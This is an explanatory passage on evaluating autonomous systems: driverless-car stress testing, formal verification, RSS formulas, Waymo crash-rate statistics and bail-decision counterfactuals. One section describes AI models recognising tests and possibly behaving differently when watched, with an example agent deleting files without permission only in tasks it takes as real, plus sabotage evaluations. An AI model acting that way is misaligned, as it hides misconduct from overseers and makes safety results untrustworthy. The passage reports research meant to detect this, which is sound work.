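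*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposes dividing the domain into small regions, each with its own limits. One example is a street lined with parked cars. If driverless cars treated every parked car as certain to hide a child, traffic would stop. Koopman and colleagues would therefore let a car assume a low risk in the middle of the night and a higher one when children are nearby, and make it slow right down when a ball rolls into the road. Under this scheme, the street in Santa Monica where a Waymo car hit a girl would belong to one region at drop-off time and another at midnight, so a good record at midnight would be little guide to how the car should drive at drop-off time.

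The testers next turn each region into scenarios described by a few numbers. For a car that cuts in, these might be the gap, the difference in speed and the time it takes to change lanes. The choice of numbers can hide a fault. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses four driver models to show that the effect of this choice depends on the system under test. One model brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, and another only brakes gently. A scenario that leaves out how the car ahead gradually slows might be good enough for the hard-braking model but misleading for the gentle one, which needs the earlier warning that the gradual slowing gives.

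Developers may also tune a car to the scenarios on the list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a program does well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. Keeping some scenarios secret helps, but the secret ones are still limited to what the same testers can imagine.

In a simulation, the car's real software receives artificial sensor data and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates what happens next. Testers can also replay a recorded drive and substitute a different action. To find errors in the simulator, they repeat some of the scenarios on a track with dummies and compare the braking points, the paths and the results. A crash that happens only on the track is more serious than one that happens only in the simulator, which wastes some of the testers' time. It means that the simulation missed a fault, perhaps because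 the simulated tyres grip too well in the rain, and the same fault may have gone unnoticed in thousands of scenarios that nobody repeated.

A simulator's model of how people behave is harder to check than its model of tyres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one car's accident rate almost perfectly. The developers then change the car's policy, and once in 100 million times the new policy makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old policy never made this movement, so nobody had a reason to model the confusion, and the simulator doesn't predict the crash. The example shows that a simulator can be accurate for one policy and wrong for the next, but not how often this happens. Testers should compare the simulator with the track again after any large change to the policy.

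### Searching for failures

Most simulated drives are uneventful. If a car crashes once in 100 million runs, testers who generate runs at random will need about 100 million of them to see one crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a way to steer the simulation towards failures, which its developers tried out on a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, it works roughly like this:

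1. The testers define the failure, here a collision with the pedestrian. They decide what the search algorithm may disturb, such as the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and estimate how probable each disturbance is.
2. At each time step, the algorithm picks a disturbance. The car's software responds as it normally would, and the simulator works out the new positions.
3. At the end, the algorithm receives a score. Improbable disturbances lower it, and a run without a collision loses a large number of points, usually more if the car stayed far from the pedestrian.
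4. The algorithm repeats the scenario many times and increasingly favours the choices that led to high scores.
5. The testers receive the most probable sequence of disturbances it has found that ends in a collision.

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(sequence) = p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the situation at that moment. Suppose that in each half-second the pedestrian walks on normally with probability 0.9, stops with probability 0.05 and speeds up with probability 0.05. Over six steps, a particular collision that needs one sudden stop has a probability of 0.9⁵ × 0.05, or about 3%. One that needs three surprises has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.05³, or about 0.009%. The algorithm should report the first, which is also the one that engineers should fix first.

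The search can use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible futures and returns to the promising ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the search controls only the simulator's random-number generator, so testers don't need access to the system's internal workings. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the scores, found likelier failures than tree search did and was more efficient. That solver still needed the system's internal state and a separate search for every starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both requirements. Another version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which helps testers check whether an update has introduced a fault.

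The most probable collision may not involve a bad decision by the car. If a pedestrian runs into the side of a stationary car, for example, the car's decision to stop was still good. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable collisions and to rediscover the same kind of failure. Corso and colleagues therefore add knowledge about driving to the search. According to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), researchers have changed the score to favour collisions in which the car broke a safety rule and to reward failures that differ from those already found.

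Step 1 also depends on the unknown frequencies, because what counts as "most probable" is based on the testers' estimates of how pedestrians move and how sensors fail. If the algorithm finds no collision, the car may be safe, or the search may have been too weak to find one.

### Proving something about every decision

Formal verification can rule out a bad decision if the system is simple enough and somebody can state exactly what counts as bad. In one common method, model checking, a computer checks every possible run of a program, or of a model of it, for any that break a stated rule.

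Nobody can check every possible case for a robot together with the whole world around it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) therefore checks only the part that makes the decisions, which in these robots is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "this square is empty", that the program treats as true. Sensors can produce an endless variety of readings, but these affect the decision only through a small number of beliefs, and a computer can try all of those beliefs. The aim is to prove that the robot never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe.

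Their smallest example is a rescue robot that looks for a person under rubble on a grid of three squares by three. It visits an unchecked square, records the square as empty if its sensors don't detect anyone, and moves on. The bad decision would be to leave when, on its own information, somebody might still be there. The rule against this is

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

where □ means "at every moment", B means "the robot believes", → means "only if" and ∨ means "or". Each time the program asked for sensor data, the model checker explored what would follow if the robot saw a person and what would follow if it didn't. In every run, the robot believed it could leave only if it believed that it had found the person or that the whole area was empty.

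If the sensors miss a person in the middle square, the robot records the square as empty, finishes its search and leaves the person under the rubble. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the robot's choices given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. To prove that the robot will find the person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. If the person crawls from an unchecked square to a checked one, the robot may never find them.

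A proof of a robot's decision-making is useful to an evaluator who wants to judge a decision by the information available at the time. If a rescue robot leaves someone behind, investigators who have such a proof can focus on the sensors, the motors and the person's movements. Testers can also use the proof's assumptions as a list of things to measure.

Dennis and colleagues also used the method on programs for controlling satellites and for a car's cruise control, but it needs a program whose beliefs can be read. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering has no list of beliefs to check, and neither do the language models inside AI agents. Even for suitable programs, the proof gives a yes or a no, while an evaluator may want a probability. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) uses PRISM, a model checker that can handle probabilities,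 and examines whether a robot could run such checks while working, to help it choose between plans.

### How far behind is safe?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies the idea of proof to a car's movements rather than its reasoning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed RSS as a set of mathematical driving rules, designed so that a car that obeys them never causes a crash, although another driver may still hit it. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes RSS as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that can be checked. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) is a recent example of work on RSS.

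The best-known rule gives the smallest safe distance behind another car:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as b_max, and the rear car accelerates at a_accel until it responds, then brakes only as hard as b_min.

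Take two cars at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 7.5 m at its original speed and another 0.25 m because it is accelerating. It is now moving at 16 m/s and needs 16² / 8 = 32 m to stop. The front car stops in 15² / 16 ≈ 14.1 m. The safe distance is therefore

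7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 25.7 m

or about 1.7 seconds of driving. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| Rear car can always brake at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 51.2 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 39.8 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which keeps this distance, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, will never hit the car in front. Like the proof about the rescue robot, this one depends on its assumptions. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s², or ice prevents the rear car from braking at 4 m/s², the cars may crash even though the rear car followed the rule.

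Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula, in a study supported by Intel, Mobileye's parent company. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough as long as the front car brakes harder. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car is faster for the first 1.25 seconds and gains about 1.9 m, so if it started any closer than that, it would hit the front car before either had stopped. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases. Testing can reveal that people are applying a formula to situations its proof doesn't cover, even when the proof is sound.

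### Who chooses the numbers

The formula comes from physics, but someone has to choose which braking figure to assume for the car in front. Many cars can brake harder than 8 m/s² on a dry road, so using that figure allows a shorter gap but leaves some risk of a crash. A higher figure would be safer, but it would lengthen the gaps and slow the traffic. Choosing the figure therefore means deciding how much risk to accept for convenience, even though it looks like an engineering constant.

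Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness, which could differ from place to place. *SafeCast* (2025) presents a traffic prediction program that infers the limits from how surrounding vehicles have been moving. This makes its predictions more realistic and less cautious, but a driver who has been braking gently can still brake hard if a dog runs into the road.

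Regulators seem the best choice for the final decision, because the people in the car ahead carry part of the risk and a manufacturer has a commercial reason to prefer short gaps. But one set of numbers wouldn't suit all conditions. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances from 1.4 m, when the rear car has far better brakes and grip, to 727 m, when the rear car is on ice and the front car isn't. A car that always kept 727 m away would be useless. The values therefore have to vary with the conditions, and the car has to recognise which conditions it is in, a belief that may also be false.

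### When an AI model can recognise the test

Every test described so far works only if the system makes decisions in the test as it would in use. AI models may not, because they can sometimes detect that a task is artificial, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model then acts differently, its test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour outside tests.

Suppose an AI agent deletes files without permission in 5% of tasks it takes to be real, and never in tasks it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will see deletions in only 1% of runs. If it also mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, users will see deletions in 4.5% of tasks. Tests can also overstate the problem, because a model may behave worse when it detects that a simulation has no real consequences.

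*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated AUROC, the probability that a random test record scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so future models may well do better still. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues had found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

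These figures don't show that models notice tests when nobody asks, or that they act on what they notice. The figures also depend on which collection of records is used. In a separate comparison of real-use records, Li and colleagues found that which model had written the record accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the internal activity of six models instead of asking them questions. It reports that, for each model, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

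*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models said, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had models act as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. These counts can only be a lower bound, because models may recognise a test without writing it down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this and found very few such remarks in its own tests.

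Part of the problem is again simulator error. In these tests, another language model plays the user and makes up the tools' results, and Souly and colleagues noticed that it sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. They built a more realistic set-up that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in it, models could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Given one of each, the best model identified the simulated session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

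The sabotage tasks were still recognisable as tests in the same set-up because they are unusual requests. Few real users ask a model to help reduce its own instinct for self-preservation. Better simulation can't fix that, but Souly and colleagues note that it would matter less if the same tasks also came up in real use, because the model would then treat them as possible tests there too.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two findings. One group found in 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often a model acted covertly. Another found in 2026 that this had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Both results may be right, since the researchers studied different models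 and behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method is promising, but it requires access that outside evaluators often lack.

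Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how well the model recognizes tests beside the results of every safety test. This seems especially important if a developer uses the results in a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. Their result is some evidence that the models are safe to use as research assistants, but it would be stronger if the models had been unable to tell the sabotage tasks from real work.

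## Measuring results in real use

Once a system is in use, evaluators can count what happens instead of predicting it, so their results don't depend on an accurate simulator. To interpret a count, they also need to know how much the system was used. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car and that a person might have reported to the police. They found 16 in 2023 and 47 in 2024. But the cars drove 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024, so crashes per million miles fell from 1.75 to 1.18.

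### Rates and intervals

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, the amount of activity in which the events could have happened. Exposure is usually miles for a car, and it might be deliveries for a hospital robot or tasks for an AI agent.

A rate based on a few events is uncertain, because a slightly luckier year would have given a different count. Statisticians usually describe rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If we expect μ events on average, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

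P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of μ that would give a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the real one or lower, and the lower end is the value that would give a 2.5% chance of a count as high or higher. We divide both ends by the exposure to get rates. The 16 crashes in 2023 give an interval of 1.0 to 2.8 per million miles, and the 47 in 2024 give 0.9 to 1.6. The apparent improvement between the two years could easily be due to chance.

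### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If a system has never failed, its observed failure rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that it can't fail. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives a simple upper limit called the rule of three. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time:

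(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So if a hospital robot makes 300 deliveries without losing a sample, we can be 95% confident that it loses no more than about one in 100. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has been harmed.

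Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied the same reasoning to deaths on the road. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, testers would need

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars had a death rate 20% below the human one, testers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are much more common, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were no worse than humans at the reported rate.

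Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove by test-driving before release that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. That still seems right. Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 275 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, but only after the company had decided that this was safe. Driving that far also isn't enough to settle the question of deaths, because RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are none. Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference. It includes deaths in its count of serious-injury crashes.

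### Three crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo compares its driverless cars with average human drivers in five urban areas. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles. The company reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.8%. These figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

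For a count of 3, the Poisson interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. This gives the following comparison:

| | Crashes | Per million miles | Reduction from benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of interval | 0.62 | 0.002 | 99% |
| Waymo's count | 3 | 0.011 | 95% |
| Upper end of interval | 8.77 | 0.032 | 85% |
| Human benchmark | 58 | 0.21 | – |

If Waymo's cars had the same underlying rate as the benchmark, a count this low would be practically impossible. So if the counts and the benchmark are about right, the result is strong evidence that the cars have fewer of these crashes than the average driver in the same places. Waymo announced the figures as "20x fewer", but the exact difference is uncertain, and the interval runs from about 7 times fewer to more than 90 times fewer.

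With so few crashes, a few missing cases could noticeably change the result. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious enough to count, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would double to 6. The reduction would still be large, but it would fall from 20-fold to 10-fold, or about 90%, with an interval of roughly 77% to 96%.

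The results for single cities need more caution. Waymo's charts show a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area, because its cars had no serious-injury crashes there. The rule of three shows how different those three results are:

| | Miles (millions) | Upper limit, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
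| Atlanta area | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The limit is far below the human rate in Los Angeles and only just below it in Austin. In Atlanta it is above the human rate, so the clean record doesn't show that the cars are safer there. Average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of driving 8.6 million miles there without a serious-injury crash.

### A count by the insurers' researchers

Waymo chose the methods for its own comparison, although it has published them in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, released a preprint that provides a check from outside the company.

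Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, submitted by Waymo, Cruise and several other companies. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 that weren't on a public road, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving, and two more that had no usable description. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736.

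For each crash, researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which drove about 50 million miles, for a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. According to police records, human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

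The results varied by city. The intervals in this table come from the Poisson method above:

| | Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
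| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The result for Austin, the apparent exception, is based on only two crashes, so the true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. In Waymo's newer data, which covers 21 million miles in Austin, the rate of injury crashes is 84% below the benchmark.

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues compared their answers with signs of police involvement in the records. They found such signs in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the crashes they had rejected, which they take as a hint that their count may be too high. But they had rejected 577 crashes, and 16% of those is about 92. Across all three groups, about 180 crashes had some police involvement, which is more than the 159 they counted. This doesn't show that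 the count is too low either, because police involvement doesn't always lead to an entry in the state's crash database. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of those cars' crashes involved the police, and a crash rate based on those 83 would still be 59% below the human rate.

The IIHS study is only partly independent, because it uses Waymo's mileage and the companies' own descriptions of their crashes. It is a good check on how Waymo classified its crashes and chose its benchmark. It wouldn't reveal a crash that Waymo never reported, although hiding one would be risky because NHTSA can investigate the company.

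### Choices that change the answer

The reporting threshold can reverse the result. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate in police records. Counting only the 25 clear "yes" cases gives 0.5, which is 88% lower. The first comparison is unfair because people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, but anyone who divides the raw number of federal reports by Waymo's mileage is making it. Waymo (2025) also notes in its data release that new federal reporting requirements took effect after 16 June 2025. These excuse companies from reporting some minor crashes, so the number of reports could fall even if the cars drove as before.

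Human drivers also fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human crash rate it uses as a benchmark by about 47%. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the corrected benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Some correction is clearly right, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit each city. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmark for serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in that comparison.

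Crash rates can be compared fairly only if they count the same thing. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one. A company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is in it, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles as comparable to about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for humans. But the incidents include near-misses and come from several places, while the mileage covers only California. Because of these two problems, which the paper warns about, we can learn very little from the comparison.

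Both Waymo and IIHS leave freeways out of the human benchmark, because Waymo's cars had driven few or no driverless miles on them. Even on the remaining roads, nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. This might mean that Waymo's cars spend more time on slow streets, or that they avoid more crashes on fast ones. Teoh and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no mileage data broken down by speed limit.

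A crash is less likely to injure someone if the car is empty, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. This would lower Waymo's injury rate even if its cars drove no better than people. But airbags can deploy in an empty car, and Waymo's rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed is also 82% below the benchmark. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

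Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, based on 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The cars' age seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

Neither comparison considers who was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. It found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

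Counting every crash, not just those the driverless car caused, keeps the effects of poor braking decisions in the total. A car that brakes for no good reason may get hit from behind, and the law will often blame the other driver. Waymo's data gives some reason to watch for this. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. In the IIHS study, they ran into the car ahead 91% less often than humans did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Both sources count every crash. Fault is more useful afterwards, when evaluators are choosing which decisions to examine.

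These comparisons cover only Waymo because no other company publishes the mileage they require. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, for every company that files federal reports. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars may be especially good at intersections. But the share would also be smaller if its cars were worse than humans at everything else, and without mileage there is no way to tell. Companies with good records also have more reason to publish, so Waymo's results are a poor guide to its competitors.

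### Why San Francisco looks so different

In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. IIHS reports a 35% reduction, but its figure includes crashes with only property damage. For crashes with injuries, IIHS found 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for humans, a 76% reduction, which closes much of the gap.

Waymo's San Francisco benchmark for injury crashes by human drivers is still more than five times the IIHS figure, at 6.71 per million miles. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and geography probably explains most of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco County. Waymo uses local data and, since its January data release (Waymo, 2025), has given more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Dense districts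 generally have more crashes per mile, so this raises the benchmark.

Other differences probably contribute. Waymo's data runs 18 months longer, and the official mileage for human drivers in the San Francisco area jumped by 29% in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be an error. The two sources also count Waymo's crashes differently. Waymo includes any crash with a reported injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out many minor cases, such as when someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is about twice the IIHS figure.

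A third source gives an even higher human crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes research on leased ride-hail cars in San Francisco, which Cruise used as a benchmark. The research estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million, which is 27 times the IIHS rate for all police-reported crashes. The review criticises the researchers for choosing a higher figure than the one they had described with "high confidence".

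Waymo's local benchmark seems better for judging whether its cars are safer than people driving on the same streets. It relies on more modelling than the IIHS benchmark, but Waymo publishes the map data behind it, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The IIHS figure is still useful because the reduction still appears in a much less favourable comparison.

None of these benchmarks represents an attentive driver like the one in Waymo's simulations. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road, so nobody can calculate the crash rate for that kind of driving.

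### What a crash rate leaves out

A crash rate records a risky decision only when somebody gets hurt or something breaks. Suppose a fleet's cars drive too fast past queues of cars outside schools, and this seriously injures a child once in every 50,000 passes. If the fleet makes 5,000 passes a year, it has about a 90% chance of going a year without such an injury. Its crash rate for that year would probably be the same as if the cars had slowed down.

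Evaluators can find such habits sooner by counting the risky choices themselves. In this example, they would have 5,000 events a year to study instead of one every ten years. They can also count illegal turns, very close passes or, as NHTSA has done, failures to stop for school buses. But someone has to decide in advance which choices count as risky, and a car that avoids all of them may still do something dangerous that nobody thought to include.

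Many bad decisions cause harm without a crash. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, describe a Waymo car that held up an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and moved the car. Other cars have stalled during power cuts, and one kept driving while teenagers hung out of its windows. A human driver would probably have noticed the teenagers and stopped. Yarin and Anand, who used to work on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that removing the driver also removes someone who could protect passengers and help people outside the car.

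These harms should also be measured as rates. Yarin and Anand report that Waymo called the emergency services nearly 99 times in its first nine months in Austin, for passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out. It's hard to judge whether that is a lot, because they don't give the number of rides or say how often human taxi drivers make similar calls. Calling for help may also have been the right decision. For the blocked ambulance, it would help to know how often driverless cars meet emergency vehicles, how often they get in the way and for how long, and the same figures for human drivers.

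The hardest harm to measure is a rare disaster that affects many cars at once. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new risk of autonomous vehicles, and a faulty software update could have a similar effect. The Poisson intervals above assume that crashes are independent, so they don't account for a single cause that makes hundreds of cars crash in the same hour. If such an event happened once every ten years on average, a fleet would have about a 60% chance of avoiding one in its first five years. Waymo's record to June 2026 shows about 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, and one attack that caused 100 such crashes would more than cancel that benefit.

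## Estimating what a different decision would have led to

To judge a system's decisions, we often need to know what would have happened if it had decided differently, which nobody can observe. A crash rate only counts what followed the decisions the system made. If a hospital robot takes the corridor and loses a blood sample, no log can show whether the sample would have arrived safely through the lobby. Evaluators can only estimate what would have happened, which is called a counterfactual estimate. For a single case, this is often little better than a guess, but across many similar cases, evaluators can sometimes estimate the average result of a different choice quite well.

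### What bail records leave out

After an arrest, American judges decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 105 fail to appear in court. The other 300 stay in jail, so nobody knows how many of them would have failed to appear if released. If the judge had released everyone, anywhere from 105 to 405 defendants could have failed to appear.

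The decisions under review also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive well beyond criminal justice. A lending program gets repayment data only on the people it lends to, and a delivery robot that avoids icy routes collects no evidence about how it would perform on ice.

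A judge may jail a defendant for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Jailed defendants therefore might not have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record. Evaluations that assume the two groups would have behaved alike are misleading because they ignore the judge's private information, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

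*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly gets round this using records from New York City, where some judges are more lenient than others and chance largely determines which judge gets which case. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those fail to appear. Stricter judges see similar defendants and release 800, of whom 100 fail to appear. From the 900 released by the lenient judges, an algorithm picks the 100 it rates as riskiest, and the researchers count those as jailed. If 40 of the 100 failed to appear, the algorithm has released 800 people with 80 failures, compared with 100 for the stricter judges. The number released has to be the same in both cases, because anyone can reduce failures by jailing more people.

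This method, called contraction, uses only outcomes that somebody observed, but it can't test what would happen if the algorithm released people whom the lenient judges had jailed. To simulate a full replacement of the judges, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from the records of similar released ones. In that simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate. Alternatively, the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. ("Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.)

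The headline figures are therefore weaker evidence than the contraction result, though *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and works out more formally what differences between judges can reveal. When judges see information that isn't in the records, the data may give only a range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives such ranges for some ways of scoring errors.

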